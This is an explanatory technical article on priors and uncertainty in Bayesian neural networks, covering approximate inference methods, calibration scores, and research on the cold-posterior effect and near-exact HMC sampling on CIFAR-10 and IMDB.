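# Priors and Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks: Cold Posteriors, Simple Gaussian Priors and Learned Priors

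## What are the prior, the posterior and the uncertainty estimate of a neural network?

A Bayesian neural network assigns a probability distribution to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights. Bayesian training starts with a distribution over all possible settings (the prior) and updates it on the training data to get the posterior. The network then predicts by averaging the predictions of different settings, weighted by their posterior probability. The main purpose is to produce probabilities that people can rely on. When a medical classifier gives diagnoses 60% probability, about 60% of them should be correct, and its probabilities should be less extreme for a scan unlike any in its training data.

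David MacKay and Radford Neal developed Bayesian methods for small neural networks in the early 1990s. In modern networks with millions of weights, practitioners nearly always use the same simple Gaussian prior for every weight, and many of the resulting networks predict worse than ordinarily trained ones unless practitioners artificially sharpen the posterior by setting a parameter called the temperature below 1. Some researchers blame the prior and propose richer or learned ones. Others blame data augmentation, the likelihood, or the approximations that make it feasible to average over the posterior.

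### From prior to prediction

Write θ for all the weights of a network and D for the training data, a set of inputs x with their labels y. The *likelihood* p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the observed labels. For an image classifier this is the product, over the training images, of the probability that the network gives to each correct class. The *prior* p(θ) is the distribution over the weights before the training data come in. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*:

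p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator, p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ, is the *marginal likelihood* or evidence, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. It does not depend on θ, so it cancels when we compare the posterior at two settings of the weights, and textbooks often shorten the rule to "posterior ∝ likelihood × prior".

To predict the label y* of a new input x*, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. This is the *Bayesian model average*:

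p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network. In practice, researchers sample several weight settings from the posterior or a substitute for it, run the input through the network with each setting, and take the unweighted average of the outputs.

The average combines uncertainty from two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a blurred photograph or a label on which human annotators disagree. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the readings keep varying however often one repeats the measurement. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data to pin down the weights. A classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat will do badly on cats, and more cat pictures would fix this.

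In the formula, the likelihood term p(y* | x*, θ) represents the aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of the posterior represents the epistemic uncertainty, as Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*. If networks drawn from the posterior give different answers to the same input, the data have not determined the answer, and this disagreement is the practical sign of epistemic uncertainty. For a numerical prediction, the total variance is exactly the average of the variances that the individual networks predict (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their mean predictions (the epistemic part).

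### The Gaussian prior and weight decay

The usual choice of p(θ) is the *isotropic Gaussian prior*, under which the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and shared variance v. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) finds no theoretical evidence that this prior is preferable to others and attributes its popularity to its well-understood mathematics. The prior is also hard to judge, because the distribution of individual weights gives little indication of which functions the network is likely to compute.

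Most people who train networks already use this prior, knowingly or otherwise. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule with a Gaussian prior gives

−log p(θ | D) = −log p(D | θ) + ‖θ‖² / (2v) + constant

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For a classifier, −log p(D | θ) is the standard cross-entropy loss summed over the training examples; for regression with Gaussian noise it is the squared error, up to scale. The other term is *weight decay*, the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² that engineers add to the loss to keep weights small, with λ = 1/v. (If the loss is an average over N examples instead of a sum, λ = 1/(Nv).) Training with weight decay therefore looks for the single most probable setting of the weights under a Gaussian prior, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. A small prior variance corresponds to strong decay.

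The equivalence holds only at that single point. The MAP estimate is the peak of the posterior and gives no information about how wide the posterior is or whether it has other peaks. Arbel and colleagues do not call such a network Bayesian, since it does no averaging. A prior can work well as a penalty and still produce a poor average, because the average also depends on how much probability lies away from the peak.

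### A worked example with one weight

The smallest "network" has one weight and no layers: y = θx + noise, with noise variance 1. If four observations, all at x = 1, have an average y of 3, the best estimate of θ from the data alone is 3, with a standard error of 0.5.

If θ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance v, the posterior is also Gaussian, because the noise is Gaussian. Its precision, which is one divided by its variance, is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the observations. The prior contributes 1/v and each of the four observations contributes 1, so the posterior variance is 1/(1/v + 4). The posterior mean is the sum of the observations, 12, times this variance.

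| Prior variance v | Posterior precision | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 104 | 0.12 | 0.0096 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 2.99 | 0.249 |

With v = 100 the prior barely changes the estimate from the data, and with v = 1 it shrinks the estimate by a fifth. With v = 0.01 the posterior is confident and wrong. It has a mean slope of 0.12 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, but if the true slope were 0.12, the observed average would be nearly six standard errors from its expected value.

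This happens for two reasons. A prior precision of 100 has the same effect as 100 extra observations of y = 0 at x = 1, which outweigh the four real ones. The posterior variance also does not depend on the observed values of y, so the posterior is equally narrow whether the data agree with the prior or conflict with it. When the variance of a Gaussian prior is fixed at a bad value, the error bars are therefore wrong too, and the error bars alone do not reveal the problem.

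The example also shows the two kinds of uncertainty. For a new input x, the model average is a Gaussian whose variance is 1 (the noise, aleatoric) plus x² times the posterior variance (epistemic). At x = 10 with v = 1, the epistemic part is 20, which is 20 times the noise variance. With v = 0.01 it is only 0.96, so the model predicts about 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.4, whereas a slope of 3 would give 30.

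Enough data would eventually outweigh even the narrow prior, because each observation adds precision while the prior's precision, 1/v, stays fixed. But a modern network has far more weights than training examples, so the data may not outweigh the prior in every direction of weight space. Bayes' rule also doesn't determine v. The practitioner must fix it by hand, tune it on held-out data, or choose it by maximising the marginal likelihood of the training data (*empirical Bayes*).

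### Five stand-ins for the exact average

The posterior has a formula when there is one weight, but with millions of weights it is a complicated distribution with many separate peaks, and every usable method replaces it with something simpler. These methods are called *approximate inference*, and five families cover most of the literature.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects the simulation's numerical error. Repeating this produces a chain of networks whose distribution converges to the true posterior. Each step needs a gradient computed on the whole training set, and the chain must run for a long time before its first usable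 sample, so Arbel and colleagues describe the method as too computationally demanding for ordinary use.

*Stochastic-gradient MCMC* (SG-MCMC) reduces the computation needed to run the same kind of chain. It computes each gradient on a small batch of data, as ordinary training does, and adds random noise of a calibrated size to each update, so the weights move around the posterior instead of settling at a peak. It usually leaves out the accept-or-reject step, so its samples have some error at any practical step size. Some versions alternate large steps, which move the chain from one peak to another, with small steps that explore locally.

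*Mean-field variational inference* (MFVI) gives up on sampling the true posterior and fits a simple distribution q(θ) to it, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the mean and variance of each Gaussian to maximise the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the training labels when the weights are drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. The ELBO equals the log marginal likelihood minus the divergence between q and the true posterior, so raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior. However, independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights, and q tends to cover only one peak of the posterior.

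The *Laplace approximation* starts from a network that someone has already trained to its MAP estimate. It measures the curvature of the loss there and fits a Gaussian whose variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply and large where it is flat. The common *linearised* version also replaces the network, for purposes of prediction, with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights. This is cheap, since it comes after normal training, but it describes the neighbourhood of one solution only. (In the one-weight example the posterior is itself a Gaussian, so both MFVI and the Laplace approximation would recover it exactly. Their errors begin when weights interact.)

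A *deep ensemble* averages, with equal weight, the predictions of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starts. With weight decay, each member is roughly a MAP estimate. The ensemble samples several peaks of the posterior but ignores their widths. Arbel and colleagues report that it typically beats carefully built Bayesian methods, though researchers disagree about whether it counts as a Bayesian method.

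### Scoring the uncertainty

*Accuracy* is the share of test inputs on which the most probable class is the correct one. It ignores the probability attached to that class, so researchers add scores that do not:

- *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. It has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it.
- The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which has 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. It is bounded, and some papers report its square root.
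- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each by its size.

Lower is better for all of these. Three invented classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes show how far the scores can diverge:

| Classifier | Accuracy | NLL | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its chosen class 0.9 every time | 90% | 0.325 | 0.18 | 0 |
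| Gives its chosen class 0.999 every time | 90% | 0.692 | 0.20 | 0.099 |
| Gives both classes 0.5 every time | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0 |

The two classifiers with 90% accuracy make equally many mistakes, but the overconfident one has almost the same NLL as blind guessing. Blind guessing has a perfect ECE. As Arbel and colleagues also point out, ECE can be misleading because a model can achieve zero calibration error by ignoring the input and reporting the class frequencies.

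Real methods can also do well on one score and worse on another. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared approximate inference methods on three standard image datasets and found that the linearised Laplace approximation did well on NLL but considerably worse on ECE. A claim that a prior "improves uncertainty" therefore needs to specify the score. It also needs a fair baseline. According to Arbel and colleagues, Bayesian networks beat ordinary ones most consistently on calibration, but much of one Laplace method's advantage disappears if the ordinary network also gets a simple recalibration step after training.

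All of these scores normally use test data that resemble the training data. To test *out-of-distribution detection*, researchers mix ordinary test inputs with inputs from a different source, rank them all by the model's uncertainty, and measure how well the ranking separates the two groups. The usual summary, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen input from the other source ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers use the test as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, since a model should lack knowledge about unfamiliar inputs.

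Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, ran this test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested *selective prediction*, in which the model may abstain on the inputs it is least sure of and is scored only on the rest. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it on images far from the training distribution.

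## What is the cold-posterior effect, and why did it cast doubt on the Gaussian prior?

Bayes' rule determines how much weight the data get relative to the prior. By the late 2010s, however, several groups were getting better scores from their Bayesian networks by sharpening the posterior before averaging over it. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues named this the cold-posterior effect, looked for its cause in two standard networks, and came to suspect the Gaussian prior.

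### Two ways to sharpen a posterior

Researchers control the sharpening with a positive number T, the *temperature*. A *cold posterior* is the whole posterior raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. As T falls, probability gathers around the peak, and above 1 it spreads out. A *tempered likelihood* applies the power to the likelihood and leaves the prior alone:

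p_T(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^(1/T) p(θ)

Papers use these names inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues, for example, call the likelihood-only version "posterior tempering" and leave it out of their experiments.

In the one-weight example from the previous section, with a prior variance of 1, the prior adds 1 to the posterior precision and the data add 4. Cooling the whole posterior multiplies both numbers by 1/T, so their ratio stays the same. Tempering the likelihood multiplies only the 4, so the ratio changes.

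| T | Cold posterior: mean | variance | Tempered likelihood: mean | variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.02 | 2.93 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.002 | 2.99 | 0.0025 |

As T approaches zero, the two distributions shrink to single points at almost the same rate. The cold posterior stays centred on the MAP estimate of 2.4, which the prior has influenced, while the tempered likelihood moves towards 3, the best fit to the data alone.

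Raising a Gaussian prior with variance v to the power 1/T gives a Gaussian with variance vT, so a cold posterior with prior variance v is the same distribution as a tempered likelihood with prior variance vT. For example, the cold posterior at T = 0.1 in the table matches a tempered likelihood with prior variance 0.1. The distinction therefore matters when T changes and the prior variance stays fixed.

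Variational methods can also temper the likelihood. Many papers multiply the Kullback–Leibler term of the ELBO by a weight λ below 1, which weakens the prior's influence. Wenzel and colleagues show that maximising this objective approximates the posterior with a tempered likelihood at T = λ.

### Why T = 1 should be the best temperature

The log-likelihood is a sum over training examples, so multiplying it by 1/T has the same effect as copying every example 1/T times. At T = 0.1, the four observations count as 40 and a training set of 50,000 images counts as 500,000, so the posterior becomes more confident without any new data.

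There is also a direct argument for T = 1. If the true weights are drawn from the prior and the labels from the likelihood, then the Bayesian model average p is exactly the probability of the next label given the training data. The expected NLL of any other forecast q based on the same data exceeds that of p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, which is never negative. So no other temperature can beat T = 1 on average, although one may do better by luck for a particular draw of the weights.

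In the one-weight example, the forecast for a new input x = 10 at T = 1 is a Gaussian with mean 24 and variance 21. The cold posterior at T = 0.1 gives the same mean but a variance of 3. If the assumptions hold, the expected NLL is 2.94 for the Bayesian forecast and 4.97 for the cooled one, because the true value often lands far outside the cooled forecast's range.

The argument assumes a correct prior, a correct likelihood and exact inference. If a lower temperature reliably predicts better, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. The reverse does not follow, since a wrong model can also predict best at a temperature above 1. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), misspecification produces a cold-posterior effect only when the Bayesian posterior underfits, that is, fits the data less closely than it should.

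Wenzel and colleagues also had practical reasons to expect averaging over the posterior to do well. Statisticians had shown that it beats a single best estimate for several simpler models, in some cases even when the model is wrong, and experiments with deep ensembles had shown that averaging the predictions of several networks helps.

### The two test cases and the sampler

The image task was to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. It used a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with connections that skip some layers. The text task was to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 20,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. It used a CNN-LSTM, which combines a convolutional layer with a recurrent layer that processes the text in order. Both networks had the prior N(0, I), an isotropic Gaussian with variance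 1.

The sampler was a form of SG-MCMC in which the weights move over the landscape U(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ) with momentum, friction and random kicks. One update on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of 128 images, compute the gradient of the average loss on it (including 1/n of the log prior, where n is the size of the training set), and multiply by n. This estimates the gradient of U over the whole training set.
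2. Shrink the momentum m slightly, to represent friction. Subtract the step size h times the gradient estimate, and add Gaussian noise whose variance is proportional to T.
3. Move the weights in the direction of the momentum: θ ← θ + h M⁻¹ m. The matrix M gives each group of weights its own scale, and the sampler re-estimates it once per pass through the data.

The step size starts high and falls to zero over 50 passes through the training set, then jumps back up to start a new cycle. The sampler saves one network at the end of each cycle, because the small steps there reduce the simulation error. A run on CIFAR-10 took 1,500 passes, discarded the first 150 and produced 27 networks. The text runs produced seven.

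T appears only in the noise term in step 2. With T = 0, no rescaling by M and a constant step size, the procedure is ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Lowering T therefore moves the procedure gradually from Bayesian sampling towards normal training.

### What happened at low temperatures

At T = 1 the ResNet-20 average reached 88.2% test accuracy with an NLL of 0.358, while a single network trained with SGD reached 92.22%. Accuracy and NLL both improved clearly once T fell below 0.1 and stayed better down to T = 0.0001, where the average beat the SGD network. The Brier score and calibration error also improved. On the film reviews, the average at T = 1 had an accuracy of 82% and an NLL of 0.425, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

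Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reran the published code. They confirmed the effect on CIFAR-10, where lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.46% to 91.12% and reduced NLL from 0.376 to 0.282. They could not confirm it on the film reviews, where the default settings gave 85.5% accuracy and an NLL of 0.35 at T = 1, much better than the original paper had reported. The text result is therefore the weaker of the two, and several arguments below depend on it.

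The comparison with SGD is imperfect. On CIFAR-10, SGD used a tuned weight decay equivalent to a Gaussian prior with a variance of about 0.01 or less, so the two methods differed in their priors as well as in whether they averaged predictions over many networks. On the film reviews, SGD used the same N(0, I) prior as the sampler but overfitted after about ten passes through the data. Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score from any point in training, which favours SGD. Neither problem affects the comparison between temperatures.

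Later work indicates that the ResNet underfits at T = 1. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation had low accuracy even on its training images at T = 1. Cooling improved both its fit to the training images and its test accuracy. At T = 0, the cold posterior becomes a deep ensemble.

### Papers that had already cooled

Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had used low temperatures, often without much comment. Among the papers that used SG-MCMC, Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019) used temperatures below T = 0.001. Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020) used T = 1/5 because they counted the data five times to allow for augmentation. Li and colleagues (2016) used T = 1/√n, where n is the training-set size, because of an implementation mistake. Zhang and colleagues (2020) also used a low temperature by accident, about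 0.0045, and added a study of temperature in a revision.

Papers on variational inference had done the same by setting the weight λ below 1. Osawa and colleagues (2019) used 1/5 and 1/10, and Ashukha and colleagues (2020) used values from 0.00001 to 0.001. Wenzel and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at T = 1.

### Checking the sampler

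If the sampler does not draw from the true posterior, a poor score at T = 1 is not evidence about the prior. Wenzel and colleagues tested several ways this could happen, starting with errors in the simulation. When the simulation is accurate, the momenta follow a known Gaussian, so a "kinetic temperature" computed from them should be close to T, within a range that theory gives exactly. They calculated this temperature for each group of weights and counted how many groups fell inside the 99% range. If the simulation is accurate, 99% of them should.

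| Sampler at T = 1 | ResNet-20: groups in range | accuracy | CNN-LSTM: groups in range | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling by M and cyclical steps | 98.9% | 88.2% | 95.4% | 82.0% |
| Cyclical steps only | 97.7% | 88.5% | 76.1% | 51.3% |
| Rescaling only | 90.5% | 88.0% | 49% | 74.5% |
| Neither | 67.6% | 86.9% | 38.4% | 50.0% |

The text model needed both techniques to do better than guessing. On the ResNet, accuracy stayed between 87% and 88.5% however good the simulation was, so simulation error explains little of the four-point gap to SGD. However, the check only tests whether the chain moves correctly through the region it is in, so a chain can pass while missing large parts of the posterior.

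A second suspect was the missing accept-or-reject step. HMC, which includes it, was too expensive for the ResNet, so the comparison used small networks with one to three layers of ten units. Wenzel and colleagues drew a network from the prior, used it to label 100 random training points, and then ran both samplers with a matching prior. In this setting T = 1 must be best on average, so any cold-posterior effect would have pointed to the sampler. Both methods did best at T = 1, and their predictions agreed closely. (The experiment could not use the N(0, I) prior, because networks drawn from it put nearly all points in one class.)

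This result supports the theory and shows that the sampler works on an easy problem. An online review with the same title as the paper, *How good is the Bayes posterior in deep neural networks really?*, doubts that the result carries over to realistic models. That doubt is reasonable because a ten-unit network trained on 100 points is a much simpler target than a ResNet-20.

Computing gradients on small batches adds noise, which might have the same effect as a higher temperature. Wenzel and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images, and temperatures below 1 did best at every batch size. The smallest batches, which have the most noise, gave the best NLL, the opposite of what we would expect if noise were the problem. Izmailov and colleagues interpret the corresponding text results differently, noting that the CNN-LSTM did well at T = 1 with large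 batches. They also argue that small-batch noise and the missing correction step both widen the distribution the sampler draws from. If so, lowering T would partly cancel the sampler's error.

Averaging more than 27 networks would improve the result at T = 1, but not enough to match the colder posteriors. Networks sampled at T = 1 differ more from one another than colder ones do, so a small sample gives a noisier average. Wenzel and colleagues measured how NLL fell as they added networks and extrapolated the curve to an infinite number. The ResNet's NLL at T = 1 would reach 0.341, compared with the measured 0.358 in the table's first row.

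They also tested whether the sampler's noise erases a benefit that SGD gets from its random starting point. They trained a ResNet with SGD, switched to the sampler for 500 passes, and then switched back. SGD recovered its original accuracy, so the sampler had not destroyed anything SGD needed to reach it.

### The "dirty likelihood"

Wenzel and colleagues thought the likelihood was unlikely to be the cause, because SGD uses the same likelihood as the Bayesian network and works well. But common training techniques alter the likelihood in ways that Bayes' rule does not cover. *Data augmentation* trains the network on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. *Batch normalisation* rescales the signals inside the network using the statistics of the whole batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

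Data augmentation can make the likelihood "dirty". Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one crop of an image and 0.1 on another. A proper likelihood that treats the crop as random would average the probabilities and get 0.5. Training instead averages their logarithms, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3. The sampler therefore targets a different posterior from the one the formula describes.

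To test the idea, they trained a ResNet-20 without augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with a method that treats each image separately. The best accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019, compared with 87.1% at T = 1, but the NLL was nearly the same at both temperatures (0.393 and 0.392). They called the result "slightly inconclusive" and relied on the text model, which had a clean likelihood from the start and still showed the effect.

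This is the weakest step in the paper. Cleaning up the likelihood cut the accuracy gain to 0.7 percentage points and removed the NLL gain, and Izmailov and colleagues could not reproduce the text result that was supposed to settle the question. Their later experiments suggested that data augmentation caused much of the effect.

Another proposal treats the cold posterior as an ordinary Bayesian posterior with a different likelihood. Wilson and Izmailov suggested this in 2020, raising each class probability to the power 1/T. Wenzel and colleagues replied that the new numbers no longer sum to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which sum to 0.82, while 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 each, which sum to 0.5. Dividing by the sum changes the posterior, because the sum depends on the weights. The missing probability can be assigned to an extra class that never occurs, but they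 considered it un-Bayesian to give probability to an event known to be impossible. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* disagrees, arguing that tempered posteriors are proper Bayesian posteriors for another combination of likelihood and prior, and that tuning T therefore amounts to choosing a less misspecified model.

### The case against the prior

The sampler and the likelihood did not appear to cause the cold-posterior effect, which left the prior as the remaining candidate. The hypothesis was that N(0, I) looks neutral as a distribution over weights but strongly favours certain functions, and does so more as networks grow.

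The most direct evidence against the Gaussian prior came from a *prior-predictive test*, which examines what networks do before any training. Wenzel and colleagues drew the weights of a ResNet-20 from the prior, ran all the CIFAR-10 training images through it, and averaged the class probabilities over the images. Each random network gave high probability to the same few classes for every image. Those classes varied from draw to draw, so an average over 100 draws was close to uniform and did not reveal the problem. This prior puts most of its probability on functions that nearly ignore their input, which makes it a poor choice for a task that requires telling ten classes of image apart.

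The random networks still favoured the same few classes for every image when the prior used He scaling, a standard recipe for setting starting weights that gives each layer's weights a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to each unit. Wenzel and colleagues then suspected the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input, but a prior that held them almost at zero gave the same result.

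A bad prior-predictive distribution does not prove that the posterior is bad, since 50,000 labelled images can rule out nearly all of these useless functions. The next experiments therefore measured test performance. One repeated the temperature sweep for prior variances from 0.001 to 10. The best temperature was well below 1 for every variance, and with a variance of 0.001 the network did badly at all temperatures. Using He scaling for the prior lowered performance overall and did not remove the cold-posterior effect. The paper concluded that no simple change of scale would fix the prior.

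The review criticizes the paper for never cooling the prior and the likelihood separately, so it is unclear which of the two matters. The variance sweep partly answers this, because cooling the whole posterior with prior variance v is equivalent to cooling only the likelihood with prior variance vT. For example, the run with variance 10 at T = 0.1 is also a run with a cooled likelihood and a prior variance of 1. The sweep therefore covers both kinds of cooling, though on a coarse grid.

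Another experiment varied the size of the training set. The prior matters less as data accumulate, so a bad prior should do the most damage when examples are scarce. Wenzel and colleagues compared the Bayesian average at T = 1 with an SGD search for the posterior's peak, using the same prior and likelihood for both. On the film reviews, the Bayesian average got worse quickly as the data shrank, as expected if the prior is bad. On CIFAR-10, it got worse only gradually, while the SGD network's NLL rose sharply. They described the results as inconclusive but as "somewhat" implicating the prior, although the CIFAR-10 result counts against that reading.

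The last experiment varied the depth and width of simple fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and the best temperature fell as the networks got deeper or wider. This may be because larger models can underfit at T = 1 with the same prior on each weight. If a posterior is Gaussian, U is higher at a random draw than at the peak by an average of T/2 per weight. With 100,000 weights, the excess is 50,000 at T = 1. If the data determine all of those weights, the whole excess falls on the training loss. Spread over 50,000 images, it adds an NLL of 1 per image, which is a poor fit, compared with 0.1 at T = 0.1. In a real network, the data leave many weights undetermined, so part of the excess goes into the prior term instead, but larger models can still underfit. The experiment's result is consistent with a bad prior, but larger networks are also harder to sample from, so inaccurate sampling could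 explain it too.

### What Wenzel and colleagues concluded

They concluded, largely by elimination, that the prior was a cause, though perhaps not the only cause. They judged current SG-MCMC methods accurate enough to approximate the posteriors of deep networks, and their experiments pointed to the prior. They saw little reason to approximate a posterior more accurately if it predicts badly, and called for work on better priors instead. They recommended cold posteriors only with reservations, because averaging many networks takes more computation than using one, and other kinds of ensemble may be more practical.

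None of the priors they tried removed the effect, but all were Gaussians with independent weights, so the experiments could not show whether a different shape, or correlations between weights, would help. They also mentioned Masegosa (2019), which they learned of after submitting the paper. Masegosa showed that when the model is wrong, distributions over the weights that reward disagreement between the sampled networks can predict better than the Bayesian posterior. In that case, one could keep the same prior and improve predictions by targeting such a distribution instead of the posterior.

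Researchers have since seen the effect outside image and text classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied agents that learn to play small video games with a Bayesian network, where data are scarce at first and the agent needs good uncertainty estimates to explore. Across five temperatures and 50 random starts per setting, colder posteriors clearly went with higher scores. But Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* that the best temperature varies from problem to problem and colder is not always better. They add that before they proposed a way to choose the temperature from the data, practitioners had no systematic method beyond trying a grid of values.

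## Does the effect survive when the averaging is nearly exact?

Wenzel and colleagues could compare their sampler with HMC only on networks with layers of ten units. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the same two tasks with nearly the same full-sized networks. With a plain Gaussian prior, the Bayesian average at T = 1 beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles, and the cold-posterior effect on CIFAR-10 disappeared when they turned off data augmentation. The same average did badly on corrupted images, where a colder posterior may do better.

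### What one accurate sample costs

The computation needed for each HMC sample depends on the step size and the path length, which is how far the particle travels before the accept-or-reject decision. If the path is too short, successive samples resemble each other. Izmailov and colleagues set the path length to πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. If the posterior were the Gaussian prior, each weight would oscillate with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on its random initial momentum, so each sample would be independent of the last. They expected the posterior of a large network to have about the same scale as the prior for most weights, and found this in their samples.

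The CIFAR-10 experiments used a prior variance of 1/5, so α is about 0.447 and the path length about 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 steps, and each step requires a full pass through the training data. Larger steps would need less computation but would be inaccurate. In a short trial, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at this step size to 12.5% at a step size 50 times larger, and the NLL of the uncorrected average rose from 0.331 to 0.895.

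The full CIFAR-10 experiment used three chains of 290 iterations each, or about 61 million passes through the data in total, while an ordinary network in the same study trained for 500 passes. Izmailov and colleagues split the work across 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips), and one sample still took about an hour. They present HMC as a measurement tool and say it is impractical for most real uses.

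The network was a ResNet-20-FRN, which replaces batch normalisation with *filter response normalisation*, a method that treats each image separately. They replaced the ReLU activation with a smoother function, which raised the acceptance rate, and left out data augmentation so that the likelihood had a clear meaning. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images because that number divides evenly among the 512 devices. They discarded the first 50 networks of each chain and averaged the other 720. For the film reviews they used Wenzel and colleagues' CNN-LSTM unchanged, with a prior variance of 1/40 and 1,200 networks. They chose both prior variances on held-out data rather than using the earlier paper's N(0, I) prior.

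### Had the chains converged?

HMC converges to the true posterior eventually, but a finite run may not get there. The standard check is a statistic called R-hat, which compares a quantity's variance over all the pooled chains with its variance within each chain. R-hat is close to 1 if the chains all explore the same regions and larger if they are stuck in different ones.

On test data, R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. For the weights, most R-hat values were small but some were very large, so the chains were sampling from different parts of weight space. This matters less than it might seem because the model average depends only on the functions the networks compute, and many weight settings compute the same function (exchanging two hidden units, for example, changes nothing).

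A plot of the posterior on a plane through three networks from the same HMC chain showed what looked like three separate peaks. HMC is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so Izmailov and colleagues inferred that these regions connect through other directions in weight space. For the same amount of computation, running two or three chains was only slightly better than running one.

The chains mostly agreed, with one chain and the average of the other two choosing the same class for 94% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out that every chain missed a large region of the posterior. Even so, the averaging is much closer to exact than in any earlier study of networks this size, and probably close enough to settle differences of several percentage points.

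### Results at T = 1

The HMC average had the best accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. Its calibration error was similar to the other methods', except that single SGD networks had higher calibration error on the image tasks. On five small regression datasets, it roughly matched or beat every alternative.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, with all posteriors at T = 1. The HMC row gives the average for a single chain, compared with the other two chains. The corrupted images are the test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise, at five intensities.

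| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| SG-MCMC, simplest version (SGLD) | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| SG-MCMC with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| The same with rescaling, as in Wenzel and colleagues | 87.5% | 91.0% | 73.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| MFVI | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
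| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

HMC beat the single SGD network by six points, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had found the Bayesian average four points behind. Much of the reversal comes from the baseline. Their SGD network trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images and reached 92.22%, higher than any result in this table. The Bayesian average is more accurate when no method uses augmentation, but someone who only wants an accurate classifier could still do better with SGD and augmented images.

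Wenzel and colleagues' sampler also did worst of the three SG-MCMC versions, two points below HMC. Izmailov and colleagues tuned it, so this result doesn't test the original settings. It does suggest that a sampler can pass the earlier paper's accuracy checks and still lose some predictive performance at T = 1. MFVI was the furthest from HMC of the methods that average several networks, while deep ensembles came about as close to HMC as SGLD did.

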